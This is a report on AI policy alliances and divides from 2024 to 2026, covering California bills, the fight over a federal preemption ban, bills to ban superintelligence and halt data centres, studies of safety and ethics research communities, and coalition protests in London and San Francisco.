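The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, as LAist reported, and the assembly passed it in August. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by size and ignored whether anyone was using them for risky purposes. That objection is closer to the ethicists' thinking than to the safety side's.

In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised SB 1047. Hanna said it had "foreclosed a lot of other policy" on discrimination, labour protections, copyright and openness about data. California's record in 2024 only partly supports her. A bill against discrimination by automated systems died in the legislature that August, but it also faced powerful business opponents. In September, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their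 training data and others protecting performers from unauthorised digital copies.

The alliance continued after the earlier bill's defeat. In 2025 Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored the earlier bill, sponsored this one with the Secure AI Project. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded support from civil society, labour, AI safety groups and Anthropic. Newsom signed the bill after amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

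### The federal ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Almost every group that had won a state AI law, or hoped to, stood to lose from the clause.

On 19 May the campaign group Demand Progress and more than 140 other organisations asked House leaders to drop the clause. Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025) named the Alphabet Workers Union, the American Federation of Teachers, the American Federation of Musicians, Mozilla and the consumer group Public Citizen among the signers. Their letter described abuses ranging from rent-setting software to civil rights violations to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Ethicists had complained for years about the first kind of harm and SB 1047's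 drafters had worried about the last, but the signers did not have to agree on which was worse.

Axios (2025) reported that by 4 June more than 25,000 people had signed a petition from Public Citizen, Accountable Tech and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by the former congressman Brad Carson, works on both catastrophic and present risks. It also helped organise a letter from state lawmakers in all 50 states, with Encode, Common Sense, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. The first signatories were a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota.

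Civil rights groups wrote a separate letter, in which the Leadership Conference, a coalition of more than 240 organisations, urged senators to strip out the ban "no matter how it appears". More than 50 groups signed, including the NAACP and Color Of Change. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) quoted the letter on discrimination by algorithms. Writing separately let the NAACP oppose the ban without putting its name to anything about biological weapons.

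On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Many Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators had also wanted to keep their states' powers, so the campaigners can't take all the credit for the margin. The idea soon returned, and in a letter dated 23 July, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), the groups told Trump that there was "no acceptable version of an AI moratorium". When Republicans later tried to attach a ban to a defence spending bill, Demand Progress assembled more than 250 organisations, including SAG-AFTRA, Friends of the Earth and the Children's Advocacy Institute. Congress left the ban out again. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

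### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). Its only demand is that nobody develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and until the public strongly supports it.

The institute had apparently learned from its 2023 pause letter, which gave the public no say. Under the new statement, voters could keep the ban in place even after a lab had solved alignment. The demand doesn't mention extinction. A short introduction does, but only at the end of a list that also includes economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, civil liberties and dignity. Like the pause letter, the statement doesn't mention discrimination or data workers, and it would not restrict products already on sale.

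*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute, listed Hinton, Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry as signatories. It also listed Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Religious leaders signed too, and the Center for AI Safety called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute eventually counted 134,015 signatures, about five times as many as the 2023 pause letter had in its first six weeks. No government adopted the prohibition. The Decoder noted that the pause letter had not slowed the industry either.

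A person's absence from such a list proves very little, because they may never have seen the statement, may have thought superintelligence too vague to ban, or may have refused to appear beside Steve Bannon. None of these reasons involves longtermism. Some people who use the TESCREAL critique commented on the alliance the following spring, when Tegmark spoke on a panel convened by Senator Bernie Sanders and joked about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition". Maréchal, who was Bender and Hanna's guest, accepted that people across the political spectrum thought human extinction by superintelligence would be bad. She said she would have agreed with them about the hypothetical, but "it's not happening, because it's made up".

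In March 2026 the institute published a Pro-Human AI Declaration. A good deal of it is drawn from the ethicists, including its objection to concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. It did not win over this audience. Hanna said sarcastically that the effective altruists' side was "pro-human", and Maréchal corrected this to "Pro post-human."

### Sanders's plan to halt AI expansion

Environmentalists were the first to make the demand that Sanders took up. In October 2025 Food & Water Watch became the first national organisation in the United States to call for a halt to all new data centres, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI. Its policy director, Mitch Jones, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people dismissed the idea without considering it. By December more than 230 groups had repeated the call in a letter to Congress (Food & Water Watch,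 *Sanders/AOC AI Data Center Act is Desperately Needed as Energy Bills Skyrocket*, 2026), and Sanders had adopted it.

On 25 March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, the halt would end only when Congress had passed laws that met a long list of conditions:

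- The government approves AI products before release and checks that they don't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the companies' wealth.
- New data centres don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or take subsidies.
- Affected communities can refuse a data centre, and those that go ahead create union jobs.

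The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws.

Most of these conditions come from labour, environmental and civil rights campaigns, but the bill takes almost all its evidence from the people it would restrain. Its findings quote Musk, Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and several other executives on job losses and future dangers. They also quote Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out" and both of the Future of Life Institute's letters, but no worker, union, resident or AI ethicist.

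Bender and Hanna's newsletter had already published this complaint about Sanders in December 2025, in Muldowney's (2025) *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*. Muldowney examined a report from Sanders's Senate committee predicting that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years. The staff had based the estimate on ChatGPT's analysis, cited Musk and Amodei, and interviewed none of the affected workers. Muldowney supported several of the report's proposals, including a 32-hour week and a tax on robots, but asked Sanders to stop "taking cues from AI Doomers". Her criticism of the method is right, however capable AI turns out to be.

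The writer Paris Marx also supported the policy but disputed some of the reasons given for it. In *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, Marx (2026) called a moratorium on data centres "essential", but argued that Sanders was repeating the industry's exaggerations while Ocasio-Cortez listened to experts and victims. The two politicians' public statements do differ. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine co-sponsors, and *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) replaced "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability". But the bill itself, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), keeps the original phrase, Hinton's odds and both letters.

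Maréchal went further than Marx and rejected the alliance itself. She told Bender and Hanna that too many progressives in Washington saw safety advocates fighting the tech right and concluded that they were friends. She considered this a fallacy and blamed it partly on the money that effective altruists were spending on elections, fellowships and think tanks. Colleagues at progressive nonprofits had told her they should "make common cause" with these people because the same policies would reduce both discrimination and existential risk. She answered that this was impossible because existential risk was imaginary.

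The conclusion doesn't follow, because people can work together for different reasons. An atheist can run a food bank with a church, and it will feed people whether or not God exists. Similarly, a law requiring government approval of AI products before release would protect tenants and job applicants whether or not some of its supporters also expect it to stop a rogue machine. Maréchal's point about money is better. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a Democratic primary in North Carolina in which a super PAC led by Carson backed the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, against Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed. Foushee won narrowly. The super PAC's support for Foushee gave Allam's volunteers reason to resent the safety movement, whether or not they had heard of transhumanism.

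Because the podcast's hosts were confident that the danger is imaginary, they also made mistakes about the present. The computer scientist David Krueger told Sanders's panel that leading AI companies used AI to write almost all their code. Hanna called this "bullshit" and asked whether the companies even said so. Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei, have said publicly that their model Claude writes most of the company's code. Maréchal used Torres's account of pro-extinctionists to suggest that Krueger was frightened and "giddy" at the thought of humans dying out. But Krueger had told the panel that extinction was the most likely result of building superintelligence soon, and he helps organise protests against it.

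Sanders continued in the direction they disliked. On 23 September, he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz, who expected an "existential catastrophe" if AI development continued on its current path.

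Parts of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, are surprisingly close to what Torres and Gebru want. The 2025 statement would allow superintelligence once experts and the public agreed, but Sanders and Casar's bill would ban it permanently. The bill also defines superintelligence broadly enough to include systems that merely match human abilities across a wide range of tasks, which most people call AGI. Companies could still build narrower systems, which is what Gebru and Torres recommended in 2024.

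Neither of Sanders's plans has become law. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows the House data centre bill in committee, and Cappelletti thought the superintelligence ban was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

### Which alliances formed most easily

| Campaign | Worst danger it described | Groups that took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Weapons of mass destruction and attacks on infrastructure | Safety, youth, labour, women's and Latino groups | Veto; a milder law followed in 2025 |
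| Against the federal ban, 2025 | Biological weapons, after rents and civil rights | Safety, labour, civil rights, child-protection and environmental groups | Congress dropped the ban twice |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Extinction, in the introduction only | Scientists, religious leaders, politicians of left and right | No prohibition |
| Data centre bill, 2026 | Extinction, among many other findings | Environmental groups, progressive politicians | Not passed |
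| Superintelligence bill, 2026 | Destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Progressive politicians, AI company employees | Not passed |

The fight against the federal ban brought together the widest range of groups because each wanted to protect laws it already had or hoped to get, and they did not have to agree on which new law should come first. SB 1047's supporters, by contrast, had to choose whose harms the bill would cover, and Lofgren attacked them for that choice.

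Proposals to stop something can also attract many signers. In June 2026 more than 520 organisations called for a national moratorium on large data centres, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium*. The letter named no particular bill, as Common Dreams pointed out, and its signers did not have to endorse Hinton's odds or anyone else's. But the groups the organisers chose to name, such as Greenpeace and Americans for Financial Reform, work on the environment and economic justice, so the signatures may have come mostly from one side of the divide.

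Leaving extinction out of a bill or statement seems to help less than one might expect. SB 1047 was about weapons and infrastructure, but its opponents called it an existential-risk bill because they knew who had sponsored it. Food & Water Watch supported the data centre bill because it would stop the data centres, even though the bill quotes Hinton on extinction. Still, the labour journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks about extinction were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". He didn't say how many people, or whether any union had withdrawn its support over the remarks.

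These are also campaigns that got far enough to leave a record. Organisations that distrusted each other too much to draft a letter together left no letter to find, so the cases can't show how often that happened. Signing also takes little effort, and a union that lends its name to a bill may do nothing more for it. But the cases do show that groups could campaign together without a shared philosophy. The clearest objections came from researchers and writers whose consent no campaign needed, while SEIU, SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women backed a bill that an AI safety group had co-sponsored. Maréchal's complaint about her colleagues in Washington supports this too, since she was trying to talk them out of an alliance they already thought was sensible.

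## How far apart the two research communities are, measured in 2025 and 2026

Researchers were among the critics of these joint campaigns, so the divide might be sharpest in academic work. Two teams have measured it there, one by counting how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together, and the other by examining how they treat each other's ideas in print.

### Who writes papers with whom

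For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, released in December 2025, the computer scientists Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller started with 102,329 papers that appeared at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those containing at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard any that were not mainly about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

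Roytburg and Miller classified papers with only safety terms as safety, those with only ethics terms as ethics, and those with both as mixed. They then labeled each author based on all of that person's papers. To draw the network, they kept the 4,564 people with at least two papers and linked any two who co-wrote a paper.

They then measured "homophily", the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of co-authorship links that join two people from the same camp. It was 83.1 per cent. The camps are of similar size, so the figure would have been about 50 per cent if people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp.

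The labelling rule produces some of this result by itself. When two people write a safety paper together, it counts towards the safety label for both of them. Someone with only safety papers can't have written with someone who has only ethics papers, because their joint paper would count in both records. Every link between the camps must therefore involve someone who has published on both subjects, whom the researchers presumably placed in whichever camp the work leaned towards. Roytburg and Miller checked their figure by randomly shuffling the labels among the authors. But shuffling removes both the rule's effect and any real preference for one's own camp, so the check can't separate the two.

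Mixed authors make up 51 per cent of the people in the network, against 27 per cent with only safety papers and 22 per cent with only ethics papers. This may overstate how many regular authors work across the divide, because the search terms were very broad. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "interpretability", so a fairness researcher who tests hiring software may count as mixed even if they have never thought about rogue AI. In a trial on 225 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the safety terms wrongly matched 41 per cent of the papers they should have excluded, and the ethics terms wrongly matched 56 per cent. The language model later removed most of the irrelevant papers, but the camp labels still came from the search terms.

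Roytburg and Miller also measured how far apart people are in the co-authorship network. Two people who have written a paper together are one step apart, and two who have only a co-author in common are two steps apart. The table gives the share of pairs connected within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Both in safety | Both in ethics | One in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
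| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of cross-camp pairs connect, compared with 21.5 per cent when the camp labels are randomly shuffled. This gap is the study's main evidence that the camps are further apart than expected by chance. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers connect within five steps, and the average for pairs inside a camp, 19.3 per cent, is also below 21.5. The boundary between the camps can therefore explain only part of the gap. At seven steps, the difference between cross-camp pairs and the average pair inside a camp is no longer statistically significant.

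Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that 58.0 per cent of these chains ran through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people. With shuffled labels, the figure was 52.9 per cent. A few prolific people hold most co-authorship networks together, and the divide between safety and ethics adds only about five points. The share falls to zero once the 100 best-connected authors are deleted, which the researchers also take as a sign of fragility. But the same happens with shuffled labels, because the deleted authors include all 46.

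The study suggests that safety and ethics researchers co-author less than they would if subject didn't affect who they wrote with. But many people have published on both subjects, and the two groups are not much further apart than ethics researchers are from one another.

### Four ways of treating the other field

Co-authorship can't show whether people who work apart dislike each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), released in March and revised in October, came closer by looking at what researchers wrote about the other field. It covered 3,555 papers, about half from each field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built the safety half partly from a list of labs and institutes that includes Anthropic, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so it probably represents the safety movement better than a search for words like "testing"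 does.

They rated each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Engagement" is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and "integration" is how far it brings both fields' concerns into one argument. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores on the two scales give four modes. The figures below exclude 19 papers whose full text was not online, and some of the paper counts are calculated from the study's percentages.

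| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | about 1,690 | about 1,680 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 24 | 48 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 | 38 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 | 6 |

A safety researcher is coexisting if they connect bias and loss of control in one framework but never discuss ethicists' arguments, and bridging if they use a safety method to answer those arguments. For example, reward modelling, which trains an AI system on people's judgments of its answers, raises the question of whose judgments should count. Confrontation means rejecting the other field's framing outright, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper as an example.

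Disengagement accounts for 95.4 per cent of the papers. Confrontation is rare in both fields, but about four times as common in ethics papers (1.48 per cent) as in safety papers (0.34 per cent). This fits Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to be quiet came mostly from the ethicists.

A language model rated each paper from its title, abstract and full text, and had to supply short quotations and a few sentences of reasoning with its scores. To check the ratings, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had at first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 that it had classified as disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was mediocre at first, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the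 model's reasoning wherever it disagreed with them and changed their own ratings if they found it convincing. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures are not an independent check because the model's reasoning had influenced the human ratings.

The small numbers in the table are therefore rough. Only six safety papers were rated confrontational, so changing a few ratings would noticeably alter the four-to-one ratio. The figure for disengagement is much more reliable. If the model had wrongly labelled 2 per cent of the unchecked papers as disengaged, the rare modes would gain nearly 70 papers, but disengagement would still cover more than 93 per cent.

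However, the researchers instructed the model that working on the other field's topics was not engagement in itself. A safety researcher who measures racial bias in a chatbot can still count as disengaged if she never discusses AI ethics as a field. About 75 per cent of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never refer to the other field, and most of the rest mention it only in passing.

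### Why researchers ignore each other

Fewer researchers argue about the TESCREAL critique than one would expect if it were the main thing keeping them apart. Most of the disengaged papers are simply about something else. About a fifth of them deal with making systems robust, for instance against distorted inputs or deliberate attacks, while none of the bridging or confrontational papers do. An engineer who wants an image classifier to cope with blurred photographs has no particular reason to discuss longtermism or fairness.

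Neither team compared safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring fields, so it is hard to say whether 95.4 per cent is unusual. Cardiologists probably don't discuss the assumptions of cancer research very often, and nobody takes that as evidence of conflict between the two groups.

Separate institutions probably explain more of the distance than the critique does. Roytburg and Miller point to the two fields' separate conferences, university departments and funders, which are older than the TESCREAL acronym. A doctoral student usually works on her supervisor's problems, cites the papers her supervisor cites and applies to the same funders, so she can spend her whole career in one field without hearing of Extropianism.

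The trend also fits this explanation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the language of the two sets of papers year by year and found that the two had become more alike, mainly because safety papers had moved closer to the typical ethics paper. They caution that researchers now write with AI tools, which may make everyone's prose more uniform. Still, growing similarity is hard to reconcile with the idea that the critique drove the two fields apart.

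However, researchers may also ignore the other field out of hostility. An ethicist convinced by Gebru and Torres might decide that safety research isn't worth answering, turn down invitations to collaborate and never mention the subject in print. The studies would count her papers as disengaged, just like those of a colleague who had never thought about the matter. The studies therefore can't rule out that the critique discouraged some collaborations.

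Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to list the risks and remedies central to each of the 163 papers in the rare modes. Of the 32 confrontational papers, ten dealt centrally with misleading claims about what AI can do or how safe it is, and only five with catastrophic or existential risk. Across all 163 papers, the model recorded 1,254 positions on a risk or remedy and classed about 17 of them (1.36 per cent) as opposition. Nobody checked this part of the analysis against independent human ratings, but it suggests that researchers who address the other field disagree with it less than the public quarrel implies.

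Papers are also a poor guide to activists. Conference reviewers expect a measured tone, and people put their harsher opinions in essays, podcasts and posts. Neither team collected essays like Gebru's in Wired or Torres's in Truthdig. Roytburg and Miller's sample of conference papers excludes even the academic version of the TESCREAL argument, which appeared in a journal. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their sample may miss what happens on social media and on forums such as LessWrong. A union organiser deciding whether to support a safety group's bill will usually have written no AI papers. Even among researchers, citations and shared laboratories don't reliably show who will sign the same letter or march together.

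### Joining on problems instead of worldviews

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more critical bridging, starting with "bridging problems", research questions that both fields already have reason to answer. Researchers from the two fields can work on such questions together without first agreeing about longtermism, transhumanism or how likely extinction is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately do not try to settle those disagreements, and they argue that some reflect legitimate differences in values that a healthy field should keep.

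Testing is their most promising example. About three quarters of the papers in the rare modes, from both fields, discuss what it takes to support a claim that a system is safe. Safety researchers have their own version of the complaint that benchmarks may not measure what their names suggest. For example, a tool for detecting whether a model "believes" a sentence may instead detect whether the sentence contains a word like "not". A better account of what a test can prove would help an ethicist auditing hiring software as much as a safety researcher looking for deception.

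Some problems need both fields because fixing a harm that one field studies can cause a harm that the other studies. For example, developers who tried to stop language models from producing toxic speech sometimes made them more biased against marginalized groups. Researchers need to study how such safeguards interact and who is harmed when they conflict. Similarly, safety researchers worry about misuse of models that anyone can download, while ethicists worry that restricting access would leave control with a few companies. A workable policy has to address both concerns.

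Public oversight may be the most useful of these problems for campaigners. Thirteen of the 38 bridging papers from safety discuss it, including who should audit AI companies and how companies should report incidents. Only one of the 21 bridging papers from ethics discusses it, but seven of the 26 confrontational ones do. Some ethicists who reject the safety side's framing are therefore working on the same problem as more conciliatory safety researchers.

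Roytburg and Miller make similar proposals. They suggest a single benchmark that tests both whether users can trick a model into ignoring its rules and whether it treats different groups fairly. They would also like ethicists to audit models with the safety researchers' methods for inspecting a model's internals, and safety researchers to adopt the ethicists' ways of consulting the people a system affects, since any set of "human values" has to come from particular people.

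This plan makes sense for researchers who have simply never met, but like earlier attempts at reconciliation, it doesn't address objections to the other side's donors or beliefs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that the main causes of confrontation may be private funding, lobbying and similar influences, which their study doesn't measure. They also accept that confrontation may sometimes do more good than bridging the divide, if a compromise would weaken regulation.

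### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

Both teams mention the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) as an attempt to bring the fields together. According to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian group that has joined it, the association grew out of Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, chaired a steering committee from May 2024, and the association became a nonprofit that November. It now has more than 2,000 members.

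The first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), in Paris in February 2025, leaned towards safety. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* names Hinton, Bengio and Tegmark among the prominent participants, and describes a panel moderated by Kasirzadeh that included Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism. The programme also covered disinformation and transparency. An attendee wrote in the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) that the event had mainly brought together people already committed to AI safety, but was contrasting them with opponents of regulation, not with ethicists.

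The second conference, at UNESCO's Paris headquarters in 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel there on AI, human values and social norms, where Marc Rotenberg spoke and another speaker presented an index of AI and human rights. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has become an affiliate. The CDAC Network's director chairs a working group on people's right to know when AI shapes decisions about them, a demand that would fit in the ethicists' reply to the pause letter.

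Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote that reply, has also joined the association. She sits on its community committee with her Hugging Face colleague Sasha Luccioni, who argued in a 2023 talk that AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons people think. The association receives funding from the Future of Life Institute, which Mitchell and her co-authors had criticized as longtermist. Two of the institute's grant notices, both titled *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, list general support of $1.85 million (2025) and $1.95 million (2026). Mitchell's membership shows that at least one prominent critic of the institute will work inside a body it helps to fund, though an ethicist who objects to such donors could reasonably stay away.

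Roytburg and Miller addressed their study to the association's members and pointed out that even its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

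## Protest coalitions to slow AI, 2024 to summer 2026

In 2026, people who feared that AI would cause human extinction and people who objected to what it was already doing marched together in London and San Francisco, although the TESCREAL critique gave many of them a reason to keep apart. The crowds numbered a few hundred at most, but marching together takes more trust than signing a letter together. A group that helps to organise a march has to share the platform with other groups' speakers, and its members may appear in the newspapers under placards they dislike.

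### PauseAI, Stop AI and Pull the Plug

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht two months after the 2023 pause letter, which gave the group its name and main idea. PauseAI wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful general-purpose systems, and it keeps to lawful methods such as small demonstrations and meetings with legislators. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), the Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder. Holly Elmore, who used to work on animal welfare, leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation.

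Stop AI broke away from PauseAI in 2024 over tactics. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had been involved in PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI forbids when it is illegal. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Stop AI demands a permanent international ban on AGI and superintelligence. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police arrested three of them in February 2025. In August 2026, Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* reported that Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher who had joined a Stop AI sit-in at OpenAI, was believed to be the first person imprisoned for protesting against the development of AI.

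Pull the Plug comes from the climate movement. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. It focuses mainly on the harms of existing AI products. It calls for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would make legally binding decisions about how companies may develop AI.

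### The London march

PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug marched together on Saturday 28 February 2026, from OpenAI's London office past those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. PauseAI had advertised the event as the first coalition march of AI activist groups. The groups that organised or supported it had quite different aims:

- PauseAI UK wanted a global halt to frontier research until developers know how to build powerful AI safely.
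- Pull the Plug wanted to stop the harm from current products and put them under democratic oversight.
- Assemble promoted citizens' assemblies as a form of democratic representation.
- Mad Youth Organise wanted a tax on big technology companies to pay for mental health programmes.
- Black Sox worked for global equity for Africa and the Global South.
- Global Action Plan coordinated protests against data centres around Britain that same weekend.

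PauseAI (2026) announced in its press release that the marchers wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international regulation. Hassabis had already said he would support a pause in principle. The release also quoted a spokesperson for Pull the Plug, who complained that politicians were giving AI the power to change people's lives and hurt children, "and we didn't get any say in it". The spokesperson did not mention a pause.

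The speakers mostly handled their differences by keeping to their own subjects. Rachael Kent of King's College London, who had won a £1.5 billion case against Apple on behalf of its customers, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. The philosopher Tom Stoneham talked about electricity. According to Real Media's *Pull the Plug*, he said the developers of 140 new data centres had asked for 50 gigawatts, more than the 45 gigawatts the whole country had used at its peak on the coldest day that February. Irina Tavera of PauseAI warned about autonomous weapons and argued that governments could cooperate on AI as they had on nuclear weapons.

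Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation and had worked in the AI industry for twelve years, told the crowd outside DeepMind, "We do not agree on everything," but said they had all concluded that AI development should slow down. Lurken told Transformer that nobody had to choose between the safety side and the ethics side, because people could talk about both present harms and less likely but very serious future ones.

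The marchers were as mixed as the speakers. A children's illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". A musician wanted the government to license legitimate uses of AI rather than ban it. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe but said his main worry was Bostrom's paperclip machine. The organisers had evidently reached people who don't read AI news. Transformer's reporter expected everyone to be talking about that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but the people she asked had not been following it.

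The word "pause" also meant different things to different marchers. A volunteer who wrote Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) wanted a pause "long enough for people to decide together" what to build. PauseAI UK wanted an international agency to decide when developers could safely continue. Both could march together because they didn't have to agree on how a pause should end. When a passer-by asked the volunteer for her biggest fear, she thought first of warfare and surveillance, but told him about data centres' energy and water use because it was easier to explain.

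Estimates of the turnout varied. Transformer put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a practice assembly in a church hall afterwards. Real Media estimated a couple of hundred. Evans (2026), in the hostile column *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, counted 100 at the opening rally. An Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote of "thousands", which no other account supports. The turnout was probably about 300, which made this the largest protest in Britain devoted to AI.

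The previous summer, a PauseAI protest in London had drawn only a few dozen people. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's review of its progress, estimates that attendance doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, a crowd of 50 would have grown to about 110 by February. The jump to 300 suggests the partner groups brought many of the extra people.

### Strain on both sides

*Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, a post by one attendee, criticizes the speakers for a lot of "AI hype" and calls their warnings about AGI the worst possible basis for a popular front. The attendee wanted someone to explain that "AI" is a marketing term for many technologies and a political construct that keeps old forms of power in place. The attendee also disliked seeing PauseAI presented as an equal partner, and had little time for the group "for a few reasons" that the post doesn't give,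 but still thought the mixed crowd showed potential.

Some safety supporters were also uncomfortable with the march, which differed from what either side would have organised alone. They had come to prevent extinction but heard speeches about monopolies and nuclear power stations. Chants against "techbros" started a long argument among PauseAI's British volunteers about whether such language helped.

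PauseAI UK considered the event a great success in building a coalition between "historically opposed" ethics and safety interests. In its review, the group called lost jobs and killer robots important concerns in their own right, but also "a good stepping stone towards confronting the risk of extinction". Groups routinely recruit at one another's marches, though Pull the Plug supporters might dislike having their concerns treated as a stepping stone. A citizens' assembly gives Pull the Plug an equally good chance to win over people who came because of superintelligence.

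### One demand in San Francisco

In San Francisco, the filmmaker and former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, who had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in September 2025, tried a narrower approach. His group, Stop the AI Race, asked the chief executive of every major AI company to promise to pause frontier model development if every other major lab in the world credibly did the same.

The first march, on 21 March 2026, went from Anthropic's office to those of OpenAI and xAI. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, explained that Anthropic had just removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy. He expected about 140 people, including Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Krueger, and people from PauseAI, the ChatGPT boycott campaign QuitGPT and the political group Humans First. Local television counted "dozens" (Campbell, 2026,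 *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). Transformer put the crowd between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, and described it as mostly men and nearly all white.

The march brought together at least two groups that did not cooperate with each other. PauseAI US had said in November 2025 that it had never worked with Stop AI. Four months later, Elmore spoke at Trazzi's march and Stop AI took part. Because a third party had called the march, neither group had to endorse the other's methods.

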